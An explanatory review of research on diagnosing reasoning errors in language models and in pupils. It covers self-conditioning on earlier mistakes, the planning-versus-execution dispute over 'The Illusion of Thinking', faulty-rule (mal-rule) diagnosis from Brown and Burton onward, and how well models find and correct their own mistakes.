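Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone does some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. They suggest that it comes from training models to predict the most likely continuation of a text, since a column of wrong totals is likely to continue with another wrong total. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, each with more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 after a clean history, but their accuracy still fell when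 the history contained errors.

The effect disappeared in the Qwen3 thinking models, which had learned through reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful outputs) to reason at length before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 held steady even when every earlier answer was wrong. Prompting a model to reason step by step did not remove the effect, and asking it to check its own answers did not fully remove it. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may make models aim for a correct result more than a likely continuation. The software also deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model thinks about each turn more or less independently. Removing earlier turns from the history also helped non-thinking models.

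Later experiments suggest that thinking is only a partial defence. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 with wrong answers planted in the conversation, either as the model's own earlier replies or as suggestions from the user. Performance fell by 38% on spatial mathematics problems and 40% on coding. Gemini reasoned before answering, though with a limited budget. But this trap was easier to fall into than the running total, because the models faced the same problem again and could repeat the planted answer. The experimenters also supplied no plan, so the drop could reflect worse planning, worse execution or both.

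*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) found that writing new reasoning on each turn helped Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B a lot, while keeping old reasoning in the context helped less. But clearing out old reasoning can stop some models from reasoning at all, a problem Sinha and colleagues also ran into. In a plain-text format where the history showed only commands, the base model wrote fewer than 20 characters of reasoning on 82% of turns, compared with 16% when its earlier reasoning stayed in the context.

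A single error can also persist without causing any new ones. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, process 400 records one at a time. For each record the model had to write a running count, copy a code and add two numbers, or flag the code if it had appeared before. The count was correct on all 8,000 steps across 20 runs. Serval then changed one line of the history to make the count ten too high. In all 20 runs the model kept counting from the false value and never corrected it. When a reminder of the true count preceded each message, all 20 runs returned to the right count within two steps.

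In that case the model kept adding one correctly. Someone grading only the final count would see complete failure, but scoring each turn, as Sinha and colleagues do, would show a single error, which the experimenter had introduced. Because the counting method was sound, the remedy is to restore the correct value.

All the models in these experiments are smaller or older than the strongest ones of late 2026. Self-conditioning persisted as model size increased, but the results don't show how much of it remains in the strongest models.

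### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

Researchers had argued about bad plans and bad execution a few months before the running-total experiments. In June 2025, Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on puzzles of increasing size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The models solved small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy collapsed to zero. Close to that point they also began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. The Apple team took these results as evidence of a basic limit on the models' ability to reason.

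Critics thought the models knew the method but failed at writing out a very long solution. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 moves for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. A solver that knows the method and gets each move right 99% of the time would solve 73% of five-disk puzzles, 8% of eight-disk puzzles and almost no ten-disk puzzles. On a graph of success rate against number of disks, this looks like a sudden collapse, even though the solver is equally reliable on every move.

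Alex Lawsen's reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), added that the largest puzzles did not fit within the models' output limits. Fifteen disks need 32,767 moves, or more than 300,000 tokens at ten tokens a move. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks, the models could write it. This is decent evidence that they knew the method, though such programs are common in textbooks and a model might recall one without being able to work through the moves itself. The output limit cannot explain the whole collapse, because the models were already failing at around ten disks, where the list of moves would have fitted.

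The Apple team had run a version of the plan-supplied test themselves, putting the complete Hanoi algorithm into the prompt. Accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. They found this troubling, since following a procedure should be easier than devising one. But the same result would be expected if the models already knew the procedure and were failing to carry it out. Both sides could agree that the models did not follow the steps reliably, but they disagreed about whether that counts as a failure of reasoning.

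Sinha and colleagues side with the critics. They argue that the models must have known the plan, because the models followed it correctly for many moves before going wrong. In their own task, execution can break down even when the experimenters supply everything else. Written reasoning helps a lot. When a single message listed many words to add up, DeepSeek-V3 could not manage more than six without reasoning, while DeepSeek-R1, its thinking version, managed over 100. At a required success rate of 80%, GPT-5 reached 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent, GPT-5's figure would mean about one error in 10,000 steps. Adding numbers is simpler than moving disks, so these figures do not translate directly into Hanoi scores.

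The Hanoi collapse looks mostly like failed execution, but another of Apple's puzzles, River Crossing, fits that account less well. In it, a small boat has to carry pairs of people across a river under restrictions on who may be together. Lawsen pointed out that the versions with six or more pairs had no solution, so the models could not have passed them. However, the models also failed with three pairs, where the solution takes only 11 moves. At 99% accuracy per move, a solver with the right method would succeed about 90% of the time. Something other than length must have caused that failure, and a bad plan seems more likely than bad execution.

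### Counting failures by cause

Seeing the plan also makes it possible to count how many failures come from execution. St Sauver (2026), in *Think First, Diffuse Fast*, did this with LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model. Most language models write from left to right, but a diffusion model starts with a blank for every token of its answer and fills the blanks in over many rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a plan of about 100 tokens for each of 1,319 school mathematics problems, without seeing the answers. With these plans in its prompt, LLaDA's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 87.2%.

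St Sauver then classified 169 failures by hand. In 100 of them (59.2%), the plan was right but the model got the mathematics wrong. The plan was wrong in 27 (16.0%). Another 31 had the right answer in the wrong format, and 11 had no answer that the grading program could extract.

St Sauver's rates imply that a stronger model's plans rescued about 230 of the roughly 320 problems that LLaDA had failed alone, and spoiled about 77 of the roughly 1,000 it had solved. Most of the original failures went away once LLaDA had a good plan, so the failures that remained don't show that its own failures are mostly execution errors. A few of the rescues may be partly due to plans that happened to contain the answer, which St Sauver estimates could account for at most 12% of the gain.

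To find out how LLaDA used the plans, St Sauver replaced them with faulty ones:

| Text supplied with the problem | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plan with a plausible but wrong approach | 59.3% |
| Plan for a different problem | 71.0% |
| Plan with the right approach and altered numbers | 74.5% |
| No plan | 75.6% |
| Random tokens | 78.2% |
| Real plan | 86.9% |

Plans with a wrong approach lowered accuracy by far the most. Plans with wrong numbers left accuracy roughly where it was without a plan, which suggests that the model took its approach from the plan but did much of the calculation itself. This experiment is better evidence than the hand count, because St Sauver knew which fault each plan contained and did not have to infer it from the wrong answer. The hand count rests on one person's judgement, and a plan of 100 tokens leaves some decisions to the model, so a few of the 100 execution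 errors may be small planning errors.

The balance also depends on the task. St Sauver considers the wrong choice of algorithm the main cause of failure in writing code, and a one- or two-sentence plan naming the approach raised LLaDA's score from 37.2% to 50.0%.

Liu and colleagues found a very different split when they studied games. They recorded an execution deviation when a player's input differed from the action the player intended, and a planning failure when an attempt did not achieve its stated goal. Over 144 successful runs, human players had 136 execution deviations and 1,002 planning failures, so execution deviations were about 12% of the total. Language models with supporting software had seven execution deviations and 822 planning failures over 119 successful runs, so execution deviations were less than 1%. Both groups recovered from about nine in ten of their planning failures.

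The 59% and the 1% measure different things, so they don't show that models are more careful than people, and neither is a general rate of execution slips. People had to aim at buttons on a screen and sometimes missed, while a model can send its move as a command. The definition is also narrow. If a model planned a route and miscounted the squares, it would send exactly the move it intended, and the miscount would show up as a failed plan. St Sauver would call a similar miscalculation an execution error.

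### Where error categories break down

Finer categories can help because a model may need something other than a new method or a second try. Yang and Li (2026) use five classes of student error in *Taxonomy-Targeted Error Generation for Quantitative Reasoning*. A "mental typo" is a slip in otherwise correct working. A knowledge gap is a missing definition or formula, a misconception is a faulty understanding of a concept, and a wrong choice is choosing an unsuitable procedure. "Structural blindness" is failing to see how the parts of a problem interact. The mental typo corresponds to an execution slip, and misconceptions and wrong choices are usually method errors. A knowledge gap is neither, and a solver with one needs the missing definition or formula.

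These classes are hard to keep separate. A pupil who always takes the smaller digit from the larger might misunderstand subtraction or might have picked the wrong procedure, and the written work would look the same. Yang and Li had this problem when they asked models to invent student errors of a requested class. In early trials, generators that specialised in one class often produced errors from a similar one, especially between misconceptions and wrong choices. In another trial, they gave GPT-5 the correct answers and the class definitions. An author judged that 18 of its 100 attempts missed the requested class, including half of the 20 that called for structural blindness. With GPT-5 as the judge, the miss rates were only 8% overall and 20% for structural blindness. The human labels are also an uncertain standard, because in the main experiment a single author assigned them while knowing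 which class each answer was supposed to show.

Error categories can also fail to separate a wrong method from a slip. In *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages*, Barua, Eisape and colleagues (2025) gave a reasoning model competition mathematics problems in nine languages other than English. Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted the model's wrong answers into five categories, and native speakers checked the labels. When the model reasoned in English, 47.6% of the errors were faulty reasoning steps and 21.4% were conceptual. A faulty step could be a wrong rule or a slip, so the largest category does not show which remedy to use.

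When the model reasoned in the language of the question, faulty reasoning steps fell to 34.4% of its errors. The share fell because the model also made errors that hardly occurred in English, such as endless repetition. It made more errors overall, so the lower share does not mean it reasoned better.

Giving each failure a single label can also hide other errors. Serval's original scoring program checked for errors in a fixed order and gave each line only the first label that applied. Once the running count was wrong, every later line could be labeled "counter", even if the model had also miscopied the code or added the numbers wrongly. Serval's main finding was that irrelevant text in the prompt disrupted the count far more than the other work, and the scoring alone could have produced that pattern. After an outside review, Serval scored each part of the line separately. The finding held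 up, with counting errors in all 20 runs and no clear change in the other parts.

Labeling a mistake correctly also depends on finding the right step to label. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that current models are poor at this in long agent runs. On software tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.5-397B found the exact point of failure only 17.9% and 19.1% of the time. A model that starts from the wrong step may describe that step accurately and still give the wrong cause for the failure.

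Finally, the reasoning that matters may not be in the trace. Liu and colleagues looked in the public records for evidence that models had understood each game's rules. One version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 12 of the 25 games, and its records showed that it recognised 77.5% of the rules it encountered. With different supporting software, the same model completed all 25 games, but its records showed that it recognised only 41.2%. From the records alone, the model would seem to have understood less when it completed more games.

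### Looking for the plan inside the model

If the plan is not in the text, it may still be in the model's internal states. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, looked for it in a small GPT-2-style model trained from scratch on artificial school mathematics problems. Each problem describes how several quantities depend on one another and asks for one of them. For example, given X = 3 + 2, E = 3 + X and Y = X + 2, finding Y requires computing X first, but not E. The researchers kept the arithmetic easy by letting numbers wrap around at 23, so the main difficulty was choosing what to compute next. A program checked every step and could identify the first wrong one.

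The researchers then froze the model and trained simple classifiers, called probes, on its internal states. One probe tested whether the model represented a quantity as both needed for the answer and ready to compute. On problems longer than any in the training data, this probe was right about 98% to 99% of the time across all quantities, but only about 40% to 60% of the time at the first wrong step of failed solutions. In roughly half of these failures, the model's internal state represented a quantity as the proper next step when it was not. Ye and colleagues conclude that many of the model's mistakes result systematically from wrong internal planning, not merely from the random choice of tokens.

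They also found that some mistakes were detectable before the model wrote its first step, but the evidence concerns a milder fault, in which the model sometimes computed quantities it did not need and still reached the right answer. In 51% to 83% of these cases, depending on the type and length of problem, a probe had already classified the unneeded quantity as necessary at the end of the question. For wrong solutions, they applied the probes between steps.

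The quantities that confuse the model may also be hard for a probe to read, so the probe's errors need not reveal a plan that caused the mistake. Changing the internal state and seeing whether the mistake disappears would be a stronger test. The model is also tiny by current standards. Ye and colleagues saw GPT-4 and GPT-4o make similar mistakes but could not probe those models' internal states, and they do not claim that the results carry over directly.

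Even if the probes are right, a wrong plan for one problem need not come from a wrong general method. This model tracked nearly all the dependencies correctly, which suggests it had a sound planning method and sometimes misapplied it. Teaching it a new rule for choosing steps would probably achieve little. It would make more sense to check, before each calculation, that all the inputs are known.

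## Working out the faulty rule behind wrong answers

Anyone who has worked out the wrong rule a solver is following should be able to predict its next answer. *Diagnostic Models for Procedural Bugs in Basic Mathematical Skills* (Brown and Burton, 1978) described a computer system built on that idea, meant to explain why a pupil was making a mistake, not just identify it.

### Altering one step of a correct procedure

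In *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling*, Brown, Burton and colleagues (1977) start by writing out a correct procedure as a network of small steps. In subtraction, these include lining up the numbers, comparing the digits in a column, adding ten to the top digit, reducing the next digit by one and looking up the difference. The researchers then write faulty versions of these steps, on average two or three for each correct one. The computer swaps in a faulty version, works through the pupil's test and compares its answers with the pupil's. If they match, the faulty step becomes a possible diagnosis. The program also tries combinations, because some pupils have two faults at once.

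One pupil in the 1977 report adds 328 and 917 and gets 1,345, which is 100 too many. He carries a 1 from the units column correctly but never clears it, so he adds it again in the hundreds column. Brown and colleagues point out that this would happen to a child who counts carries on his fingers and forgets to fold them back down.

Another pupil's arithmetic seemed random to his teacher for much of a school year. When a column added up to ten or more, he wrote down the carry digit and forgot the units digit. One word problem described a family that had driven 2,975 miles and had 1,828 to go. He set up the right sum, but his columns gave 1 (from 13), 9, 1 (from 17) and 3, so he answered 3,191 instead of 4,803. The teacher saw only the answer and concluded that he had trouble with word problems too. He made the same mistake in multiplication, writing 4 instead of 48 for 8 × 6.

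Brown and colleagues say that pupils are "remarkably able procedure followers" who often follow the wrong procedures, though *Repair Theory* accepts that pupils also make unsystematic slips. *Errors in Children's Subtraction* supports the emphasis on wrong procedures. It attributes many of the errors in more than 1,500 problems done by 10-year-olds to incorrect strategies rather than misremembered number facts. Simple changes to a set of correct rules, such as leaving one out or bringing one in from another kind of arithmetic, could produce most of these strategies.

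The method can only find faults that somebody has thought to include. If the network doesn't include copying out the problem, it can't diagnose a pupil who writes 9s that he later misreads as 7s. A match also doesn't explain where the fault came from. Brown and colleagues cite a view of the teacher's job as having four parts: telling conceptual errors from careless ones, identifying the exact error, finding its cause and correcting it. Their system addresses only the first two.

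### Choosing a question that separates the candidates

The solver who wrote 52 − 27 = 35 may take the smaller digit from the larger, may borrow without reducing the tens digit, or may have slipped. The next question determines how much anyone can learn about which it was:

| Next question | Smaller digit from larger | Borrows without reducing | Slipped on 52 − 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58 − 27 | 31 | 31 | 31 |
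| 61 − 36 | 35 | 35 | 25 |
| 53 − 27 | 34 | 36 | 26 |

The question 58 − 27 can't reveal a faulty borrowing rule, because neither column needs a borrow and even a solver with a faulty rule gets 31. A teacher who saw that answer might wrongly conclude that the earlier 35 was a slip. The question 61 − 36 would reveal a faulty rule but not which one, because its units digits again differ by 5. Only 53 − 27 gives three different answers, one for the correct method and one for each faulty rule.

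Some of those answers are more informative than others. A solver is unlikely to give 34 or 36 by accident. A reply of 26 would usually follow a slip, but a solver that uses a wrong rule on only some problems could also give it. A reply of 41 would fit none of the candidates and suggest that the list is incomplete.

Experienced people can choose poor questions. Brown and colleagues built a game called BUGGY, in which teachers try to find the fault in a simulated pupil by setting it problems. One team saw 17 + 5 = 13, then tried 18 + 6 and 43 + 79. They decided that the pupil added the carry back into the units column, so that 7 + 5 = 12 became 1 + 2 = 3. The game then tested this rule with 21 + 39. The rule gives 51, but the simulated pupil's answer was 15.

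Adding up every digit in the problem gives 15. It also gives 13 for 17 + 5, 15 for 18 + 6 and 23 for 43 + 79, as the team's rule does. Both of the team's questions were too similar to the first example to distinguish the two rules. Larger numbers were more useful, since the simulated pupil gave 21 for 51 + 1707, which makes little sense as a carrying error. Brown and colleagues had written a routine that worked out which faults were still possible and chose questions to distinguish between them. They dropped it because it was too slow and a simpler routine, which tried a broad range of problems, did surprisingly well.

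In *Probe Before You Preach*, Xu and Yu (2026) return to the idea and apply it to school algebra. Suppose a pupil answers −4 to (−2)². The pupil may have squared 2 and then put the minus sign back, or may have multiplied −2 by 2. Asking for (−3)² separates these explanations, because the first rule gives −9 and the second gives −6, while the correct answer is 9. Asking for (−2)³ would be a poor choice, because a pupil who puts the sign back gets −8, which is correct.

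Different faulty methods can give the same wrong answer, especially when the numbers are small. Xu and Yu examined one type of equation with fractions and two faulty ways of solving it. When they filled in the equation with numbers from 1 to 3, the two methods gave the same wrong answer in 12 of 54 versions. They do not claim that textbooks or pupils' answers show the same proportion.

One proposed system first has a language model score the possible causes of a wrong answer, including a slip. Statistical calibration then uses the scores to select a set of candidates that should contain the true cause at a chosen rate, such as 90% of cases within a topic. This rate holds only if new cases resemble those in the calibration data, and it is not guaranteed for any individual pupil. If several candidates remain, a program changes one number in the original question to look for a version where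 each candidate would lead to a different answer. The correct procedure stays on the list to represent a slip. If no such question exists, or the pupil's reply matches none of the candidates, the system requests more evidence or a teacher's help.

Even a well-chosen question leaves some doubt. Suppose there are m candidates, and the solver gives the answer that its own rule predicts with probability 1 − η, with the rest of the probability divided equally among the other candidates' answers. If a candidate had probability π beforehand, an answer that matches it raises its probability to

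(1 − η)π / ((1 − η)π + η(1 − π)/(m − 1))

With three candidates and η = 0.1, a matching answer to one separating question raises a candidate's probability from one third to 0.90, or from 0.1 to 0.67. A matching answer to a second separating question raises the 0.67 to 0.97. The calculation assumes that the true cause is one of the three candidates and that the solver doesn't change rules between questions.

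Xu and Yu make no claims about diagnostic performance. They withdrew their results tables because the script that produced them had inserted fixed numbers instead of calculating them, and they have not yet run their planned classroom study. The argument for choosing separating questions doesn't depend on those tables. Xu and Yu also compared 28 of their coded rules with the published descriptions they were meant to represent. Seven agreed, eleven were incomplete or differed in scope, and ten were inconsistent. Evidently, it is easy to make mistakes when turning a description of a misconception into a rule that makes the right predictions.

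### When people do not keep to one rule

Pupils make this kind of prediction harder by improvising. Brown and VanLehn suggest that a pupil who lacks a step reaches an impasse, a point at which the next action seems impossible, and looks for a way past it. For a pupil who doesn't know when to borrow, 2 − 7 is an impasse. They describe four ways past it, which lead to different results:

| Way past the impasse | 52 − 27 | 53 − 27 |
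|---|---|---|
| Swap the two digits | 35 | 34 |
| Write 0, since nothing would be left | 30 | 30 |
| Leave the column blank | 3 in the tens column | 3 in the tens column |
| Give up on the problem | No answer | No answer |

Taking the smaller digit from the larger may therefore be one of several improvisations by a pupil whose underlying problem is not knowing when to borrow. In the theory, borrowing without reducing the digit borrowed from has a different cause. The pupil skips a step but can still carry on, so they don't need to improvise.

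A pupil's faulty rule may change from day to day because the pupil remembers an improvisation for the length of a test, then forgets it and chooses another a few days later. Brown and VanLehn predict that pupils will switch only between ways past the same impasse. A pupil who swapped digits on Monday might write zeros on Thursday, but should not start borrowing without reducing the digit borrowed from. They had only anecdotal evidence for this pattern. If they are right, the impasse is a better target for correction than the rule behind Monday's answers, because a lesson on when to borrow would help with either improvisation. They also advise against spreading a diagnosis over several sessions, since the rule may change in between.

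The theory covers only part of what pupils do. Of the 89 faulty rules observed in pupils, 21 were among the 33 procedures it generated. The researchers could roughly double the coverage by letting the program create impasses under nine extra conditions, which they had chosen to fit the data. They left this change out because it made the theory too easy to adjust to any result. Any long list of mal-rules has a similar problem, since the more rules it contains, the more likely one of them is to match a slip by chance.

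Requiring a rule to reproduce a whole test guards against chance matches, but it leaves inconsistent pupils without a diagnosis. This could be a large group, since Payne and Squibb's study of algebra errors (1990) found that pupils rarely applied faulty rules consistently. It seems better to measure how often a rule predicts the exact wrong answer on new problems. Suppose a pupil does ten subtraction problems that need borrowing, gives the answer predicted by the smaller-from-larger rule on six and gets the other four right. The rule doesn't reproduce the whole test, but six exact matches are hard to explain as unrelated slips.

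### Whether language models can infer the rule

Language models were worse at diagnosing someone else's mistakes than at solving the same problems in *MALRULELIB*, a benchmark by Chen, Liu and Sonkar (2026). The researchers took 101 mal-rules, or faulty rules, from 67 sources on learning and mathematics education and wrote each one as a program. They paired the rules with 498 question templates, so a computer could generate both a correct solution and the work of a simulated pupil who always followed the faulty rule. One rule is borrowing without reducing the next column, which turns 561 − 526 into 45 instead of 35. For borrowing rules, the program picks digits that force a borrow, because a question like 58 − 27 wouldn't reveal the error.

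In the main test, a model sees one wrong answer from a simulated pupil and must predict the pupil's answer to another question. The second question may use the same template with new numbers, or a different template. For instance, the pupil may think that the square root of a sum is the sum of the square roots, and so answer 13 for √(x² + 25) when x is 8. If the second question is to find the straight-line distance after walking 8 blocks east and 3 blocks north, the model should predict 11, even though the question doesn't mention square roots.

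Nine models with 4 to 120 billion parameters produced these averages:

| Task | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Solve the problem correctly | 65.7% |
| Predict the next wrong answer, same template, answer shown | 56.1% |
| Predict the next wrong answer, same template, steps also shown | 64.6% |
| Predict the next wrong answer, different template, answer shown | 40.5% |
| Predict the next wrong answer, different template, steps also shown | 46.5% |
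| Apply a mal-rule described in words | 32.3% |

The drop between templates suggests that the models often copied a surface pattern without working out the general rule. Seeing the pupil's steps usually helped. On different templates, Llama-3.3-70B rose from 34.6% to 48.5%, and the best model, gpt-oss-120b, from 56.9% to 60.9%. Qwen3-4B was the exception, falling from 39.1% to 34.6%.

A wrong prediction is not necessarily a failure of diagnosis. The constraints on the questions ensure that the faulty rule affects the answer, but not that one example excludes every other rule. Someone who sees only 52 − 27 = 35 can't know whether to predict 34 or 36 for 53 − 27. Written steps would settle that case, and removing such ambiguity may be part of the benefit of showing steps.

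The models did worse when the prompt stated the mal-rule than when they had to infer it from an example, even though they no longer had to diagnose anything. Chen and colleagues suggest that a description leaves open exactly where the faulty step applies, and that training encourages models to correct mistakes rather than reproduce them. The comparison is a little uneven, since the test with described rules covered all 101 rules and the different-template test covered 77. Still, it seems sensible to separate finding the rule from applying it where possible. A language model could propose the rule as a short program, and the computer could then run it to get the predictions, much as Brown and Burton's system did.

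Ross and Andreas (2025), in *Learning to Make Mistakes*, tried to train models to be better at simulating pupils and inferring their misconceptions. Their method, MISTAKE, needs no examples of real pupils' errors. A model invents three plausible wrong answers to a question, guesses the misconception behind each, and simulates a pupil who has that misconception. If the simulated pupil gives the invented answer, the example counts for more in training. The researchers trained one copy of the model to simulate pupils and another to infer misconceptions, used them to generate new data, and repeated the process over four rounds.

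In one of their examples, a pupil must find the range of 2, 2, 4, 17 and −10, which is 27. If the invented answer is 17, the model may guess that the pupil thinks the range is the largest number. Simulating that belief gives 17 again, so the diagnosis passes. If the invented answer is 2, the model may guess only that the pupil doesn't subtract the smallest number from the largest. That is too vague to reproduce the 2, and the simulated pupil might answer 12 instead. The check therefore favours diagnoses specific enough to predict an answer.

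Ross and Andreas tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on school mathematics questions for which teachers had written wrong options and labelled the misconception behind each. The training raised the model's accuracy at choosing the option that a given misconception would lead to, but only from 40.8% to 44.4%. To test whether the model could name the misconception behind a wrong answer, Ross and Andreas ranked the possible misconceptions by how closely each matched the model's description. A case scored 1 if the right misconception came first, 1/2 if it came second and so on, and 0 if it was outside the top 25. The average score also rose slightly, from 0.178 to 0.204. Versions of the training without the check improved less. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did better on both tests without the training, scoring 66.3% and 0.271, but it was much better at solving the questions, getting 92.4% correct.

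The check can't always distinguish between faulty rules. It simulates the pupil on the same question, and both faulty rules in the subtraction case turn 52 − 27 into 35, so either would pass. Telling them apart would require the pupil's answer to another question, such as 53 − 27, but the pupil is invented, so no such answer exists.

### Applying the method to a model's own errors

Most of these studies concern pupils' errors or simulated ones. In MISTAKE, a language model made up the wrong answers on request, so they may not resemble the mistakes it makes when trying to be right. Relying on the method for a model's own failures would first require showing that a rule inferred from some of those failures predicts others.

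In the coffee problem from Kim and colleagues' experiment, if Qwen2.5-Math-7B's only fault was to convert the cup of water into 16 teaspoons, it would treat a sugar-to-water ratio of 15 to 1 as 15 to 16 and should answer about 356 instead of 690. For a ratio of 21 to 1 and a total of 704, the same rule predicts about 400 instead of 672. Experimenters could write down such predictions, then give the model the new questions and compare its answers with them. If the model got a new question wrong in some other way, the proposed rule would be incomplete or mistaken, however plausible it looked in the written working.

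The coffee problem also shows why a catalogue of pupils' mal-rules might not be enough. Qwen failed mostly when the ratio ended in 1, so a useful diagnosis has to state when the fault appears as well as what the model does wrong. Other models may have faults that no pupil has, and a catalogue built for one model may not fit another. Researchers would need to test how many of a model's errors a proposed set of rules predicts on questions that weren't used to choose the rules.

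A successful prediction does not show whether the fault was a wrong method or a recurring slip. Anyone who had noticed gpt-oss-20b writing 12 for 84 × 2/7 in the juggling problem could predict the next 12 without having found a faulty method. One way to investigate is to put the same calculation into an unrelated problem and, separately, to change the numbers in the juggling problem. An error that recurs when the same calculation appears in an unrelated problem suggests a slip in execution, while one that persists when the numbers change suggests a wrong method. The wrong use of cups and teaspoons could look like a calculation error in a single answer, but it should appear in other recipes and disappear when both quantities are already in teaspoons.

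A model is in some respects easier to study than a pupil. Experimenters can ask it the same question a hundred times, starting fresh each time, and estimate how often it uses each candidate rule, so they don't have to assume that it uses only one. If a solver answered 53 − 27 with 34 on 60% of attempts and 26 on the rest, the smaller-from-larger rule would be a strong candidate even though it didn't account for the 26s. Correcting that rule should then remove the 34s without changing the answer to 58 − 27, which needs no borrowing and should stay at 31.

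It is less clear whether the model should diagnose itself. Xu and Yu prove that further reasoning about a pupil's answer adds no information about the pupil if it draws only on the question and the answer. That condition may not hold when a model reasons about its own mistake, because its explanation comes from the same weights that produced the answer. The explanation might reveal the fault or repeat it. Either way, it can supply a candidate rule to test against the model's answers to new questions.

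## How well models judge their own mistakes

The term "self-correction" covers four abilities: noticing that an answer is wrong, locating the step that went wrong, naming the cause, and producing the right answer. A solver who has written 52 − 27 = 35 can notice the error by adding 27 to 35 and getting 62, but still not know which step went wrong. If the solver traces the error to the tens digit, the cause could still be either a faulty borrowing rule or a forgotten step. The solver may also get 25 on a second try without learning why the first one failed, then make the same mistake and write 36 for 53 − 27.

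A model can be better than another at noticing its mistakes without being better at correcting them. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, gave three models their own wrong solutions to school mathematics problems. One test asked the model to judge whether the solution was correct, and another asked it to check the solution and fix any errors. GPT-3.5-Turbo called 82% of its wrong solutions incorrect but fixed only 27% of them. Claude 3 Haiku called only 10% incorrect yet fixed 29%, probably because it solved some problems again from scratch without recognising that its first answer was wrong. The 82% may overstate GPT-3.5-Turbo's ability to spot mistakes, because Li ran the first test only on wrong solutions, and a model that called everything incorrect would have scored 100%.

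### Checking an answer without outside help

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang et al., 2023) reported that models often failed to improve on reasoning tasks when they had to correct themselves without knowing whether their first answer was right. Some of the gains that other researchers had reported depended on that knowledge. If a program asks for a revision only when the first answer is wrong, the model cannot change a right answer to a wrong one.

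Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, found that models correct their own reasoning poorly because they have trouble finding the mistakes. Leading models of the time generally struggled to do this, even in clear-cut cases. When the researchers told a model where its mistake was and had it redo its reasoning from that point, performance rose across five reasoning tasks. A small classifier trained on other kinds of problem also found mistakes better than a prompted large model did.

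That result is weak evidence about diagnosis, because continuing from a correct beginning takes no more skill than solving the problem from the start. For example, going back to the tens column helps only a solver who knows how to reduce the digit but forgot to.

Models have since become better at locating their errors, at least when their reasoning comes in separate steps. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) had eight open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters write one reasoning step at a time. When an answer was wrong, the researchers told the model so and asked it to identify the first faulty step. A program deleted that step and everything after it, and the model continued from there. The remaining text was free of errors in about 60% to 80% of cases, compared with 30% to 45% when the model had reasoned in one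 continuous stretch. A model that continued from an error-free beginning was two to four times as likely to reach the right answer.

Three other models set the standard for "free of errors", but all three chose the same step only 51% of the time. When they disagreed, the researchers used the earliest step any of them had chosen. A model could also pass by cutting too early, though the larger models mostly chose steps close to the reference.

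The gains shrank when the models had to decide for themselves whether an answer was wrong. On average, a single check flagged 68.3% of wrong answers and left 66.9% of right ones alone. At these rates, a model that gets 80 of 100 problems right would flag about 14 of its 20 wrong answers and 26 of its 80 right ones, so roughly two thirds of the answers it tried to fix would already be right. In the experiment, self-correction spoiled 10.9% of the answers that were right at first and fixed 6.2% of those that were wrong. Running nine checks and revising only when all nine found an error reduced these figures to 6.0% and 3.5%.

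Samanta and colleagues found a useful warning sign, which was that a model sometimes judged its answer wrong but then could not find a faulty step. In runs that ended this way, self-correction had spoiled 51.3% of answers and fixed 2.0%. After the researchers changed the program to restore the original answer in these cases and when the model ran out of attempts, self-correction fixed more answers than it spoiled. A model's failure to locate an error it suspects is therefore some evidence that the answer was right.

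### Why the task matters

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, got more favourable results with newer models, especially on puzzles whose answers are easy to check. In one of these puzzles, SAT, the model must set each variable in a logical formula to true or false so that the whole formula is true. Finding values that work can be very hard, but checking them only requires going through the formula clause by clause. For example, if A is true and B is false, the clause "not A, or B" fails.

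Five models answered each question, then revised their answers without outside feedback. On SAT, this removed an average of 65.66% of the errors, though the paper's accuracy figures give about 68.5% if each model counts equally. The other tests included BBEH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and HLE (Humanity's Last Exam), a set of expert-level questions. The table below shows rates calculated from the published counts of changed answers. The first number in each cell is the share of wrong answers that the model fixed, and the second is the share of right answers that it changed to wrong ones.

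| Model | SAT | BBEH, open answers | BBEH, multiple choice | HLE, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 50% / 6% | 15% / 24% | 12% / 35% | 10% / 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74% / 0% | 14% / 24% | 20% / 38% | 12% / 77% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 68% / 1% | 22% / 7% | 11% / 8% | 17% / 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 58% / 1% | 24% / 25% | 27% / 23% | 19% / 52% |
| Gemini Pro | 100% / 0% | 9% / under 1% | 25% / 3% | 16% / 27% |

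On SAT, the models rarely abandoned right answers, so they could apparently tell them from wrong ones. On HLE, Haiku's accuracy rose from 11.0% to 13.5% even though it abandoned about three quarters of its right answers. It had so many wrong answers that fixing a small share of them outweighed the loss. This gain looks more like the result of guessing again than of correcting mistakes. Stav and colleagues did not compare self-correction with a fresh second attempt using similar compute, so a higher score alone doesn't show that a model judged its first answer correctly.

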